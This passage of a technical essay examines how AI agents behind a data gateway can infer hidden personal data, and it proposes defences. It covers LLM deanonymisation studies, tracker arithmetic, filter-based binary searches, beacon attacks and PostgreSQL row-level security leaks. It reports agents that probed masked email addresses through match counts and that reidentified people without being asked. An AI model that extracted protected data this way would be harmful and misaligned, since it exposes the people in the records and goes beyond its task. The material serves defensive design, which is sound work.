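| Black | 1965 | m | 02141 | short of breath; chest pain |
| Black | 1965 | f | 02138 | hypertension; hypertension |
| Black | 1964 | f | 02138 | obesity; chest pain |
| White | 1964 | m | 02139 | obesity; short of breath |
| White | 1967 | m | 02138 | chest pain; chest pain |

Someone who knows that a Black woman born in 1965 and living in ZIP code 02138 is among these patients cannot tell which of two records is hers, but both list hypertension, so they still learn her diagnosis. The white men born in 1967 are exposed in the same way.

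A larger *k* makes it less likely that everyone in a group shares the same sensitive value, but does not rule it out. Even if only nine people in a group of ten share a diagnosis, an observer can be 90% confident that any given member has it. A stricter condition, l-diversity, requires each group to contain several different sensitive values, although one value may still be much more likely than the rest.

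A gateway faces two further difficulties with k-anonymity. First, someone has to decide in advance which fields an observer could match with outside sources, and Weld's case shows how hard that is to predict. Differential privacy avoids this by limiting one person's influence on each answer. Second, k-anonymity describes a single release, but a gateway sends out a new release with every response. Sweeney's 2002 paper describes attacks on k-anonymous releases whose publishers do not follow accompanying policies.

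### What language models add

The older methods needed data in columns, but tickets also contain free text, and language models can infer personal details from it. Staab, Vero and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), using 520 Reddit profiles containing 5,814 comments. Nine models tried to infer up to eight attributes of each user, including age, location, occupation and income. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer about 95% of the time. The models cost about a hundredth as much as human labellers and were 240 times as fast.

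One commenter complained about getting stuck at an intersection while waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 inferred that they lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre. When Staab and colleagues ran anonymisation tools on the text first, the models could still infer many attributes from regional phrases and context. A gateway's pattern masking has the same weakness, because it can remove a phone number from a ticket but would leave in a remark about traffic.

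The researchers labelled the profiles by hand, using the comments and sometimes a web search, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human readers rather than with confirmed facts about the commenters.

Model size only roughly predicts how well a model infers hidden attributes. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) compares small open models and finds that within a family such as Qwen3, the larger ones are generally more accurate. This pattern does not hold across families, since Gemma-4-12B outperforms the larger Qwen3-14B. An operator therefore cannot assume that a small model behind the gateway will infer little.

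In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) went beyond inferring attributes and identified people by name. They collected 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages, and removed the links, names and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then correctly named 226 of them (67%). When it gave a name, it was right 90% of the time. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

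For a larger test, Lermen and colleagues built a system that works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each person's posts.
2. A search finds the 100 accounts with the most similar summaries.
3. Language models choose the most likely match and check it.
4. The system gives the match a confidence score and makes no guess if the score is too low.

The system tried to find the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts. At a threshold where 99% of its guesses were right, it found 45.1% of them. Similarity search alone found 4.4%, and an adaptation of the 2008 Netflix method found 0.1%, so most of the gain came from having a model reason about the candidates.

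Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their forum account to their real name are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. In a harder test, the system had to match the two halves of a Reddit user's comments on films, using only the films and opinions mentioned. How much a person had revealed mattered at least as much as the method. At 90% precision (nine guesses in ten were right), the system matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both halves and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

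The researchers also tried transcripts in which scientists described how they use AI. Anthropic had redacted these for release rather than for a test. From 33 transcripts, the agent proposed 11 names, and the researchers judged nine correct, though they could not fully verify this.

In all these experiments somebody wanted to identify a person, but Ko and colleagues also tested whether agents identify people without being asked. They gave an agent two small tables, one of them anonymous, with exactly one person in both, and asked an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews spend more. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases and GPT-5 in 13%. When the user asked for a match without naming anyone, the rates rose to 92% and 85%.

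An instruction to protect privacy reduced unprompted matches to 7% for Claude 4.5 and to none for GPT-5. Completion of the business task fell from 97% to 92% for Claude 4.5 and from 87% to 77% for GPT-5. When the user asked Claude 4.5 to find a named customer's record, the instruction reduced task completion from 99% to 45%. Such an instruction can help, but it relies on the model to comply, and a gateway is supposed to make that reliance unnecessary.

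### Whether data minimisation solves the problem

Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should collect, keep and disclose only the data it needs for a stated purpose. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes this principle, and a gateway that strips fields applies it. If inference depends on which fields are visible, showing fewer fields should make hidden ones harder to infer.

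Withholding data sometimes removes nearly all of the privacy risk that sharing it would add. *Improving User Privacy in Personalized Generation* (2026) describes a system that keeps a user's profile on the user's device, while a more powerful model on a server drafts text without seeing it. An attacker who sees what the server sees can guess a personal attribute with 58.5% accuracy, compared with 100% if the server receives the whole profile and 55% if it receives only the user's question.

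However, the amount of data removed is a poor guide to the protection gained. Ganesh, Shokri and colleagues (2024), in *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, used several algorithms to remove as much data as possible from a dataset while keeping it useful for training a model. They then attacked what was left. In the reidentification attack, the attacker holds each person's original record and ranks the minimised records by how well they match it. If the correct record for person *i* comes in position *r*ᵢ, the risk for *n* people is

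(1/*n*) × (1/*r*₁ + 1/*r*₂ + … + 1/*r*ₙ).

A risk of 1 means that the correct record always comes first. On a set of 1,797 images of handwritten digits, the risk stayed close to 1 for most algorithms even after they had removed about 80% of the data. The mismatch between the amount of data removed and the remaining risk was smaller on records of 11,162 bank customers. The bank result is more relevant here because digit images are not much like tickets. In both cases, the attacker is unusually well informed, since they already have the complete originals.

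Dropping the same fields from every record, the method closest to field stripping, did little to reduce reidentification on either dataset because the remaining fields could still single people out. Dropping whole records worked much better because a removed record can't be reidentified.

Ganesh and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the missing values from statistical relationships in public data. The attack recovered a significant amount of the missing data even at the highest levels of minimisation because, as in the ticket example, related fields carry information about each other.

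When the researchers made the algorithm favour removing fields with many distinct values, the reidentification risk on the digit images fell by more than half for the same loss of accuracy. Favouring the removal of fields that correlate strongly with others also reduced reconstruction, though by less. *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization* (2020) reports a similar effect in film recommendations, where profiles cut down to the films that most people watch are harder to identify than profiles cut down to a person's own favourites.

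### When to remove related fields as well

Lahjouji and Colaco (2026), in *Agents That Know Too Much*, note that an agent's answers become less useful as it withholds more. But the loss can be small. In experiments on prediction models, *Data Minimization at Inference Time* (2023) finds that people may need to release as little as 10% of their information to get an accurate result. An agent that handles varied requests probably needs more information than a model that makes one fixed prediction.

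A related field is most clearly worth removing when the task hardly uses it and removing it makes the hidden information much harder to infer. In the ticket example, suppose the agent assigns new tickets but doesn't need to know who is handling the old ones. Removing the engineer's name from old tickets lowers the probability of a flaw from 92% to 27%. Removing the priority as well would bring it back to 2%, but the agent then couldn't tell which tickets are urgent. If 27% is still too high, the company could withhold the security team's tickets altogether and leave the others intact.

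Removing a field does not hide its value if another visible field carries the same information. For example, if only the highest priority has a one-hour deadline, an agent that sees this deadline can infer the hidden priority. The company then has to remove the deadline as well or accept the inference.

Making a field coarser often interferes less with a task than removing it. For example, a task that needs a customer's approximate age works as well with the birth year as with the full birth date. Golle found that sex, ZIP code and full birth date singled out 63.3% of the US population in 2000. Replacing the full date with the month and year reduced this to 4.2%, and using only the year reduced it to 0.2%. For 90% of people under 50, at least 39 others shared their sex, ZIP code and birth year.

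Removing staff names to hide the email addresses is probably not worth it. The gateway could replace the names with arbitrary numbers and restore them after the agent had assigned a ticket. But the agent could no longer tell a customer who was handling the problem, and anyone who knew an engineer's name could still guess the address. It is more sensible to assume that such addresses are known.

A company can measure the risk in its own data before choosing. It can take past tickets whose notes it knows, give a capable language model only the minimised responses, and ask it to guess what the notes contain. It can then compare the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer. Repeating the test without a particular field shows how much removing that field would reduce the risk, and running the agent's normal tasks on the same data shows how much the removal would impair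 its work. A poor score gives only limited reassurance, because a later model or an observer with better outside information may guess more accurately.

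## Recovering individual records from counts and totals

In one trial by Millstone and colleagues, the gateway correctly masked a field of email addresses, but the agent still learned part of what the field contained. It searched for records whose address included "@partner" and got two matches, then searched for "yara" and "singh" and got one match each. The agent could tell from the number of matches whether each guess was right.

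The leak occurs because the backend, which holds the data, compares the agent's filter with the real addresses before the gateway masks them in the response. Removing the match count from the response would not help, because the agent can still count the rows.

The automatic check recorded no failure in this trial because no complete address reached the agent or its answer. Of the two language models that judged the answers, one classified this answer as disclosing a protected fact, and the other as revealing only the existence or kind of the protected data. A further search for addresses containing both "yara" and "singh" would have shown whether the two strings belonged to the same person, and more searches could have revealed the rest of the address.

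### How much a yes-or-no answer reveals

A search that matches either one record or none answers a yes-or-no question, so it reveals at most one bit, the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. A series of *q* such answers has at most 2^*q* possible outcomes, so it can distinguish at most 2^*q* values. Eight answers can therefore identify one of 256 possible salaries.

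Suppose a salary is a whole number of thousands between $0K and $255K, and the true figure is $90K. The agent cannot see the salary but can filter by it, and it asks whether the person earns at least a certain amount:

| Question | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|
| At least $128K? | No | $0K–$127K |
| At least $64K? | Yes | $64K–$127K |
| At least $96K? | No | $64K–$95K |
| At least $80K? | Yes | $80K–$95K |
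| At least $88K? | Yes | $88K–$95K |
| At least $92K? | No | $88K–$91K |
| At least $90K? | Yes | $90K–$91K |
| At least $91K? | No | $90K |

The number of questions depends on which filters the tool accepts. If the agent can only test whether the salary equals a particular figure, most answers are "no" and rule out only that figure, so it needs about 128 questions on average. Recovering text takes more questions but is still feasible. With a "starts with" filter, an agent can find a ten-letter name in at most 250 questions, 25 for each letter. If the filter can compare names alphabetically, 48 questions are enough.

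Larger counts can carry more than one bit, and a total can reveal a number directly.

### Subtracting one permitted total from another

An obvious defence is to refuse any query that matches very few people. *The Tracker* (Denning, Denning and Schwartz, 1979) shows how to get around it, with examples from a small invented database of university employees and their political contributions.

| Name | Sex | Department | Position | Salary | Contribution |
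|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | M | Computer science | Professor | $20K | $50 |
| Baker | M | Mathematics | Professor | $15K | $100 |
| Cook | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25K | $200 |
| Dodd | F | Computer science | Professor | $15K | $50 |
| Engel | M | Statistics | Professor | $18K | $0 |
| Flynn | F | Statistics | Professor | $22K | $150 |
| Grady | M | Computer science | Administrator | $10K | $20 |
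| Hayes | M | Mathematics | Professor | $18K | $500 |
| Irons | F | Computer science | Student | $3K | $10 |
| Jones | M | Statistics | Administrator | $20K | $15 |
| Knapp | F | Mathematics | Professor | $25K | $100 |
| Lord | M | Computer science | Student | $3K | $0 |

A database gives users only counts and totals, and refuses any query that matches fewer than 2 or more than 10 people. Without the upper limit, a user could ask for the total of all salaries ($194K) and the total for everyone except female computer science professors ($179K). The difference, $15K, is the salary of the only female computer science professor.

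The questioner knows that Dodd is a woman and a computer science professor, and wants to know her salary. A direct query would match one person, so the system would refuse it. But it answers these four:

- The number of women is 5.
- The number of women who are not computer science professors is 4.
- The women's salaries total $90K.
- The salaries of the women who are not computer science professors total $75K.

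The counts confirm that Dodd is the only female computer science professor, and the totals give her salary, $90K − $75K = $15K.

This method is called an individual tracker, and it extends earlier work by Jan Schlörer. If two conditions *A* and *B* together single out a person, the tracker *T* is the group that meets *A* but not *B*. For any count or total *q*,

*q*(*A* and *B*) = *q*(*A*) − *q*(*T*).

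Schlörer's original version used only counts, so the questioner had to guess Dodd's salary and test each guess. Totals make guessing unnecessary.

### One tracker for the whole database

An individual tracker works for one target, but a general tracker works for everyone. It is any group *T* of suitable size, and the questioner can choose it without knowing anything about the target. If *C* is a group that is too small to query directly, then

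*q*(*C*) = *q*(*C* or *T*) + *q*(*C* or not *T*) − *q*(everyone).

The first two terms count each member of *C* twice and everyone else once, so subtracting the figure for everyone leaves the figure for *C*. If the system refuses to give the figure for everyone, the questioner can get it by adding *q*(*T*) and *q*(not *T*).

Let *n* be the number of people in the database, and suppose the system answers only when between *k* and *n* − *k* people match. The method always works if

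2*k* ≤ size of *T* ≤ *n* − 2*k*.

Since *C* has fewer than *k* members, this leaves room to add them without exceeding the upper limit. A similar formula handles groups too large to query.

In the example, *n* is 12 and *k* is 2, so *T* must have between 4 and 8 members, and the seven men can serve as *T*. The salaries of Dodd and the men total $119K, those of all the women total $90K, and those of everyone total $194K. Dodd's salary is therefore $119K + $90K − $194K = $15K. The same seven men would also work as the tracker for Flynn or Lord.

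Raising *k* does not help much. No general tracker exists once *k* exceeds *n*/4, but other combinations of queries may still work. With *k* = 4, the system answers only queries that match between four and eight people. The questioner can still ask for the total contributions of the four mathematicians ($900) and of the mathematicians together with any female computer science professors ($950). Subtracting the first total from the second gives Dodd's contribution, $50.

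Suitable groups are also easy to find. Denning and colleagues prove that a database with at least 4*k* records has a general tracker whenever queries can sort the records into at least 2*k* + 1 distinct groups. Denning and Denning write in *Data Security* that finding a tracker takes at most log₂ *S* queries, where *S* is the number of possible combinations of characteristics. For a million combinations, the limit is about 20 queries.

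The 1979 paper concludes that a database cannot both keep individual records completely secret and give exact statistics for any group a user chooses. The same conflict arises if a gateway removes salaries from records but lets an agent request totals for groups the agent defines.

### Genomic beacons

A genomic beacon is a web service that helps researchers find useful genetic data while revealing very little about it. A researcher asks whether any genome in the collection has a particular variant, such as an A at position 11,272 on chromosome 1, and the beacon returns only "yes" or "no". *Privacy Risks from Genomic Data-Sharing Beacons* (Shringarpure and Bustamante, 2015) showed that these answers can reveal whether a particular person's genome is in the collection.

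The attacker must already have all or part of the person's genome, and asks the beacon about variants in it. If the person is in the beacon, every answer should be "yes", apart from errors in the data. If not, a "yes" means that someone else in the beacon has the same variant. The attacker uses a statistical test to compare the two explanations. About 5,000 questions are enough for a beacon of 1,000 people, and Shringarpure and Bustamante needed only 1,000 questions to detect a Personal Genome Project participant in an existing beacon.

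Raisaro, Tramèr and colleagues, in *Addressing Beacon re-identification attacks*, made the attack much faster by asking about the rarest variants first. Suppose a variant accounts for a fraction *f* of the copies of that stretch of DNA in the population. Each person has two copies, so a beacon of *N* people that does not include the target answers "yes" with probability

1 − (1 − *f*)²ᴺ.

With 1,000 people and a variant found in 1% of copies, the answer is almost certain to be "yes" whether or not the target is present, so the attacker learns almost nothing. For a variant found in one copy in 10,000, the probability of a "yes" is about 18% if the target is absent. The probability of three such answers in a row is then about 0.6%, so getting all three is strong evidence that the target is present.

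In a test on a beacon of 251 people of European ancestry, an attacker needed three questions to detect every member, with a false-positive rate of 5%. This attacker knew how common each variant was in the population the beacon drew on. An attacker who used figures for East Asian populations instead needed 36.

In *Beacon project mitigates privacy risks while maximizing value of responsible data sharing*, the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), the organisation behind the beacons, responded that the scenario was exceptional because the attacker must already have the genome of the target or a very close relative. This requirement does limit the attack, and someone with a person's genome already knows a great deal about them, but the genome does not show that its owner joined a particular study. *Federated discovery and sharing of genomic data using Beacons* notes that being in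 a study may reveal sensitive facts such as HIV status or a mental health condition.

### Looking up every phone number

WhatsApp shows users which of their contacts have accounts. The app sends phone numbers from the user's address book to WhatsApp's servers, which return the registered ones. Each answer is useful and fairly harmless, but anyone who checks enough numbers can build a list of WhatsApp's users.

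In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) did this for almost the whole world. They generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers in 245 countries and checked them through an unofficial client that could send 50,000 numbers per request. Each session checked about 7,000 numbers a second, and the researchers ran up to five sessions at once from one university server. At that rate, the whole list takes about three weeks. They found 3.5 billion accounts.

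WhatsApp did not block the server, although the researchers made no attempt to hide what they were doing. The only ban was temporary and followed a mistake by the researchers. Earlier studies were much smaller. In 2012, a team tested 10 million numbers and found 21,095 accounts. In 2021, another team tested 50.5 million US numbers in 34 days and found 5 million accounts.

Other requests returned profile pictures and "about" texts that users had made public. Registration alone can be sensitive. The researchers found accounts in China, Myanmar and North Korea, where WhatsApp is banned.

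A large number of possible values gives limited protection if the real ones follow a pattern. Austria has about 9 million people and more than 500 billion possible mobile numbers, and checking them all would have taken nearly a year. Researchers cut the list to 480 million by looking at which blocks of numbers were in use. Email addresses and ticket numbers usually follow patterns too, so an agent with a lookup tool could list a company's staff or tickets in a similar way.

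### Minimum group sizes

A minimum group size stops someone from asking directly about one person, but not from using a tracker, which adds other people to the group and subtracts them afterwards. In all of these attacks, according to Denning's *Secure Statistical Databases with Random Sample Queries*, the user controls which records a query covers. A minimum size therefore works better when users have less control.

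Raisaro and colleagues tested a beacon that answered "yes" only if at least two people had the variant, and their attack no longer identified anyone. A user of such a beacon cannot add people to a query the way the questioner added the men to Dodd. However, the rule hid about 40% of the variants in the test beacon. These were the rarest ones, which are often the most useful for research.

For salaries or contract values, a company can fix the groups in advance. Denning and Denning describe a partitioned database, which stores records in groups of some minimum size and answers queries only about whole groups. Subtraction can then isolate a group but not a person. However, users cannot get statistics for groups that cut across these divisions, and the operator has to rearrange the groups as records are added or removed. The operator also has to watch for changes over time, because if a group's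 total rises by $60K on the day one person joins, anyone who compares the two totals learns that person's salary.

Minimum sizes are unsuitable for tools that return individual records. The support agent often needs to find one particular ticket, and a rule that refused searches with a single match would prevent that. The company should apply the minimum to reporting tools and control record searches in another way.

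### Restricting filters on hidden fields

The gateway can prevent the row-count leak more directly by refusing any search that filters by a field the agent may not see. Under this rule, the agent could not have tested "yara" or "singh" against the masked addresses.

Millstone and colleagues recommend distinguishing between filter conditions fixed by the policy and those chosen by the agent, because a ban on all filters that use hidden fields would also disable the gateway's own rules, such as one that returns only tickets whose hidden "region" field matches the agent's region. The agent cannot vary a fixed condition, so it cannot use one to test a series of guesses.

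The restriction has to cover more than explicit filters. If a general text search includes the private notes, a search for "vulnerability" returns the tickets whose notes contain that word, even though the gateway strips the notes from the response. Sorting by a hidden salary reveals who earns more. Totals and averages need a separate rule, because the questioner who found Dodd's salary filtered only by sex, department and position, which could all be visible fields.

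The restriction also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that receives a message from a colleague may need to find that person by email address, which requires filtering on a masked field. The company could provide a separate lookup that accepts only a complete address. An agent could still use it to confirm a guess, but not to work out an address piece by piece.

This is probably the first restriction to add for the support desk, since triage rarely requires searching the private notes or the staff email addresses.

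### Coarser counts

A gateway can also make its answers less exact. If it rounds each total to the nearest $10K, the women's salaries come to $90K and those of the women who are not computer science professors to $80K. Each true total could be up to $5K higher or lower, so the questioner learns only that Dodd earns no more than $20K.

Rounding makes each attack less precise, but a questioner can narrow the range by repeating the calculation with different groups. Denning and Denning note that adding records also works. Suppose the gateway rounds ticket counts down to the nearest ten and reports 40 tickets about a product. A customer who can see this figure opens three more tickets, and the count changes to 50 after the third, so the original number was 47. A gateway can make this harder by adding random error to its answers.

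The loss of accuracy hardly matters for a monthly report, but it can be a problem when the numbers are small. A manager deciding whether to call in another engineer needs to know whether two or nine urgent tickets are waiting. Coarser counts also achieve nothing if the response includes the matching records, because the agent can count them.

### Rate limits and limits on distinct records

A rate limit caps the number of queries in a given period. It works against enumeration on the scale of the WhatsApp study, which needed billions of lookups, but it does little against an attack on one person. Two totals revealed Dodd's salary, and three answers could identify a member of a beacon. A limit low enough to stop these attacks would also stop almost all ordinary work.

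WhatsApp now estimates how many distinct accounts each user has looked up over the lifetime of their own account, and sets tighter limits for users who appear to be collecting data. A simple cap on queries would have restricted normal use, because the app repeatedly looks up the same contacts during conversations. Gegenhuber and colleagues helped test the new measures and found them effective by early October 2025, about 13 months after they first reported that limits were missing.

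A support desk could do the same by limiting how many different employees an agent may look up in a day. An agent copying the directory would quickly reach the limit, but one assigning tickets within a single team rarely would. Someone would have to approve exceptions for unusual jobs, such as a review of the whole directory.

Beacons can use a finer limit that accounts for how much each answer reveals. In the design by Raisaro and colleagues, every user has a separate budget for each person in the beacon. Each "yes" that draws on that person's genome uses up part of the budget, and more of it if the variant is rare. When the remaining budget is too small for a query, the beacon leaves that person out of the answer.

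The budget corresponds to a probability *p*. The beacon stops using a person's genome when another "yes" would bring the probability of the user's run of "yes" answers, calculated as if that person were absent, below *p*. With *p* = 0.1 and variants that each have an 18% chance of a "yes" without the person, the beacon can use the person's genome for the first answer. A second "yes" would lower the probability to about 3%, so the beacon leaves the person out.

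*The Portuguese Beacon* (Oliveira, Sant'Ana and colleagues, 2026) puts this design into practice. In simulated attacks with *p* = 0.1, the beacon answered an average of 20 queries before it hid the target. The researchers also simulated honest users asking about randomly chosen variants, this time with the real beacon's setting.

| People in the beacon | Average queries before the budget affected a result | Users affected on their first query |
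|---|---|---|
| 2,504 | 1.7 | 30% |
| 10,000 | 5.0 | 10% |
| 25,000 | 8.3 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 32.5 | 0% |

The budget restricts honest users heavily in a small beacon and modestly in a large one. It applies only to data that users have no permission to see in full, so their alternative would be no access to that data.

All of these limits rest on the assumption that one person cannot act as several users. Oliveira and colleagues calculate that even with *p* = 0.5, five users who cooperate and know the setting can identify someone, so they keep the real value of *p* secret. The assumption is especially weak for agents, because one person may run many at once. A gateway that gives each agent its own allowance therefore also needs a shared limit for all the agents working for the same person.

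## What refusals, errors and empty results reveal

Query auditing, unlike a cap on the number of queries, accounts for what the answers disclose in combination. The system records every answer it has given and refuses a new query if the answer, combined with the old ones, would disclose something protected. Denning and Denning mention restrictions of this kind, which depend on the records a user has already accessed, and warn that they can be very difficult to implement.

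In the database of university employees, an auditor that had already given the women's total salary would refuse to give the second total that the tracker needs to find Dodd's salary. But the questioner can also learn from a refusal.

### A refusal that gives away a salary

Suppose the questioner knows that the highest salary among Adams, Baker and Cook is $25K, and asks for the highest salary among Adams and Baker. The auditor looks up the true answer, which is $20K. Giving that answer would show that Cook earns $25K, so the auditor refuses.

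A questioner who knows how the auditor works can consider both possibilities:

- If Adams or Baker earned $25K, the answer would be $25K. Cook could then earn any amount up to $25K, so the auditor would have answered.
- If Adams and Baker both earned less, Cook would have to earn $25K, so the auditor would have refused.

The auditor's refusal to release the $20K figure reveals that Cook earns $25K, which is the salary the refusal was meant to protect.

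One refusal can reveal several people's private data. Suppose a questioner knows that three salaries total $45K and asks for the highest. The answer would reveal everyone's salary only if it were $15K, exactly a third of the total. If the auditor refuses because the answer would reveal salaries, the questioner can infer that all three people earn $15K.

### Simulatable auditing

Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim (2005), in *Simulatable auditing*, proposed a remedy in which the auditor decides whether to refuse without looking at the true answer. It uses only the queries and its earlier answers, which the questioner also has. Lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin describe this condition using a simulator, a program that cannot see the database but makes the same decisions as the auditor. If such a program exists, the questioner could run it to predict every refusal, so the refusals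 reveal nothing new.

When the first auditor refuses, the questioner can infer that Adams and Baker both earn less than $25K. A simulatable auditor makes the same decision for every salary list that fits the answers so far, so its refusal rules out none of those lists.

The drawback is that the auditor has to refuse a query if any list in *S* would lead to a disclosure. It would refuse to give the highest salary among Adams and Baker even if Adams earned $25K, which would make the answer harmless. It would also refuse to give the highest salary among Adams, Baker, Cook and Dodd, because Dodd might earn more than $25K and the answer would then be Dodd's salary. It could answer if the query also included Engel, because an answer above $25K might be either Dodd's or Engel's salary.

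Totals are easier to audit. The two totals in the tracker differ by Dodd's salary whatever the figures are, so the auditor can spot the problem from the queries alone. Auditing is harder when the values have known limits. Contributions can't be negative, so a total of $0 means that everyone in the group gave nothing. An auditor that guarded against every possible disclosure would have to refuse even the first total, because any group might have given nothing, so a practical auditor has to accept a small chance of disclosure.

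According to *An Efficient Online Auditing Approach to Limit Private Data Disclosure*, existing auditing methods also need a lot of time and memory, and these demands become excessive when users can request arbitrary statistics and the policy forbids narrowing a value to too small a range. *Statistical Database Auditing Without Query Denial Threat* proposes a different remedy, in which the system works out everything a refusal reveals and takes it into account in later decisions. This requires solving a series of optimisation problems.

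The auditor's history, like a query limit, has to cover all the agents that work for one person. But with a shared history, an agent that doesn't know what the others asked can no longer predict the refusals, so it learns something about their queries from each one.

A full auditor is probably too restrictive for most support desks, but any gateway can benefit from the principle behind simulatable auditing, which is that a refusal should depend only on what the caller already knows. If a rule denies access to tickets whose private notes mention a vulnerability, each refusal reveals that the ticket has such a note. A rule that denies access to all of the security team's tickets reveals nothing new if the agent can already see which team owns each ticket.

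Other decisions can leak information in the same way. If changes to top-priority tickets wait for the on-call engineer, the "pending" status reveals the priority to an agent that cannot see it. If the ticketing system leaves out empty fields, a refusal under Redpanda's strict rules for missing fields shows that the ticket has no private notes.

### What the rest of the response reveals

Web services often distinguish between "forbidden" and "not found". If the support desk's gateway does this, an agent that tries ticket numbers one after another can learn which tickets belong to other teams and how many those teams receive. The gateway can return "not found" in both cases, but the two responses must then match in every detail, and small differences are easy to miss. In 2026, the developers of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, fixed a flaw that let people without an account find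 out whether a user name existed. The server's responses revealed this when an administrator had changed a particular login setting from its default.

Error messages can be more specific. A ticketing system might reject an update with the message "cannot close: linked to security incident 311". The gateway can replace all such messages with a general failure, but then the agent cannot tell whether it made a mistake it could correct. It is better for the gateway to check the agent's arguments before contacting the ticketing system. Errors from this check depend only on what the agent wrote and the published input rules, so they can be detailed. Errors from the ticketing system should stay general.

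An agent can sometimes work out how many records the gateway removed even when the response omits the total number of matches. Suppose the ticketing system returns 100 tickets per page, newest first, and the gateway removes 37 of them. The agent receives 63 tickets and a cursor, the marker it uses to request the next page. If it knows that full pages hold 100 tickets, it can infer that 37 are missing and use the dates of the remaining tickets to estimate when the missing ones were opened. A cursor that reads "start at ticket 101" also reveals how many are missing. The gateway can prevent both leaks by fetching more tickets until it has 100 that the agent may see, and by issuing its own random cursors. Gaps in the ticket numbers may still show that other tickets exist.

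Search ranking is harder to clean because the ticketing system may calculate it from hidden text. If the search covers private notes, a ticket can appear near the top because of a word that the agent never receives. Leaving the notes out of the search does not fully solve the problem. Many search engines give rare words more weight, for example using the formula

weight = log₁₀(*N*/*n*),

where *N* is the number of tickets and *n* the number that contain the word. Suppose there are 10,000 tickets and the agent can work out from the relevance scores that "ransomware" has a weight of 3. The word must then appear in 10 tickets. If the agent can see only two of them, the other eight belong to other teams. Removing the scores makes this calculation much harder, though the order of the results still carries some information. The safest option is a separate search index built only from what the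 agent may see.

A mask can also confirm that a value exists. If the gateway shows a placeholder in a ticket's "settlement amount" field only when the field contains a value, the placeholder reveals that there is a settlement. This doesn't matter for staff email addresses, because everyone has one. Millstone and colleagues call a reply that reveals the existence or category of protected data, but not its value, an "Honest Witness" disclosure. To prevent it, the gateway can put the same placeholder in every ticket, including those with no settlement, or strip the field from all of them. The tool's description can also reveal that a field exists, so the production version of Millstone and colleagues' gateway removes stripped fields from the description too.

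### Row-level security in PostgreSQL

Database designers have had to deal with these leaks for years. With PostgreSQL's row-level security, the owner of a table writes a condition that determines which rows each user may read or change. For example, a manager may see only the accounts they manage. Denning and Denning described the same basic mechanism in 1979. If a user searches with condition *C* and restriction *R* applies to that user, the system searches for "*C* and *R*".

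The order in which the database checks the two conditions matters. PostgreSQL's *Rules and Privileges* illustrates this with a view, a stored query that people can use like a table. The view shows a list of phone numbers but leaves out those that begin with 412. A user can recover the missing numbers as follows:

1. The user writes a function that prints whatever it receives and always returns "true".
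2. The user declares that this function costs almost nothing to run.
3. The user searches the view for rows on which the function returns "true".
4. The database, which tries to run cheap checks first, applies the function to every row before it removes the numbers beginning with 412.

The search results correctly omit the hidden phone numbers, but the user's function has already printed them all. Preventing users from writing functions does not fully solve the problem, because many built-in functions include their input in error messages. If a user asks the database to convert phone numbers to another data type, it may fail on a hidden number and quote that number in the error.

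An error can reveal a value even if the message does not quote it. Suppose a query computes 1/(salary − 90), with salaries in thousands of dollars, and the database evaluates this for every row before it removes the ones the user may not see. The query fails with a division-by-zero error if anyone earns $90K, including people whose rows are hidden.

PostgreSQL solves this by applying the security condition first. For views, the owner has to turn this on with the "security_barrier" setting. PostgreSQL may still run functions marked as leakproof before the security condition, because they have no side effects and reveal nothing about their inputs except through the value they return, which never reaches the user for hidden rows. Many simple comparisons, such as equality tests, are leakproof. Functions that put their inputs in error messages are not, and neither is division, because it can cause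 an error for some values.

This protection can make searches much slower. An index lets a database find matching rows without reading the whole table, but PostgreSQL cannot use one on protected rows if the comparison is not leakproof. In a mailing-list discussion, *Per-role disabling of LEAKPROOF requirements for row-level security?*, a developer calls this the roughest edge of row-level security and asks for a way to turn the requirement off for chosen users.

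Some leaks remain by design. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* warns that data consistency checks always ignore row-level security. If account names must be unique, the database has to reject a duplicate even when the existing customer is hidden, and the rejection reveals that the customer exists. References between tables cause a similar leak because, as the PostgreSQL wiki's *Row security* explains, a user can test whether a hidden record exists by trying a change that depends on it. An agent that can create records through a gateway can learn about hidden records in the same way. The company can avoid the leak from duplicate names by requiring names to be unique only within each team, or by having the system generate them.

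Other leaks come from programming errors. PostgreSQL keeps samples of its data, including lists of the most common values, to help it plan searches. Until a fix in 2025, users could read sampled values that row-level security was supposed to hide, according to PostgreSQL's *CVE-2025-8713*. Fixes in 2017 and 2019 had been meant to close this type of leak. PostgreSQL's list of flaws for 2026 includes one that let certain insert commands read protected rows and another that could expose hidden values despite the "security_barrier" setting. Both scored 4.3 out of 10 for severity and affected all five supported versions.

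Even without such flaws, users may be able to infer how much hidden data there is or which values are common by examining the database's plan for a query or measuring how long the query takes. PostgreSQL's documentation advises owners worried about such attacks that "it is probably unwise to grant any access to the data at all".

An agent that can write its own database queries may be able to use any of these routes. A company can remove many of them by limiting the agent to a few fixed searches, where it fills in values such as a product name or a date but cannot choose the functions. The database would still reject duplicate records, so that route would remain.

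### When the agent does not know what is missing

The safest response for secrecy is often the one a system would give if the hidden data did not exist. In an example from PostgreSQL, a user named Alice tries to change the administrator's name, and the database reports that it updated 0 rows, as it would if the administrator's row did not exist. In another example, a policy requires administrators to connect from the machine that runs the database, and the table appears empty to an administrator who connects over a network.

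An agent may treat a filtered result as complete. Suppose 40 customers have reported that they cannot log in, but the support agent can see only the three tickets that belong to its team. Those tickets are accurate, but the agent wrongly concludes from them that few people are affected, tells a customer so, and gives the ticket a normal priority.

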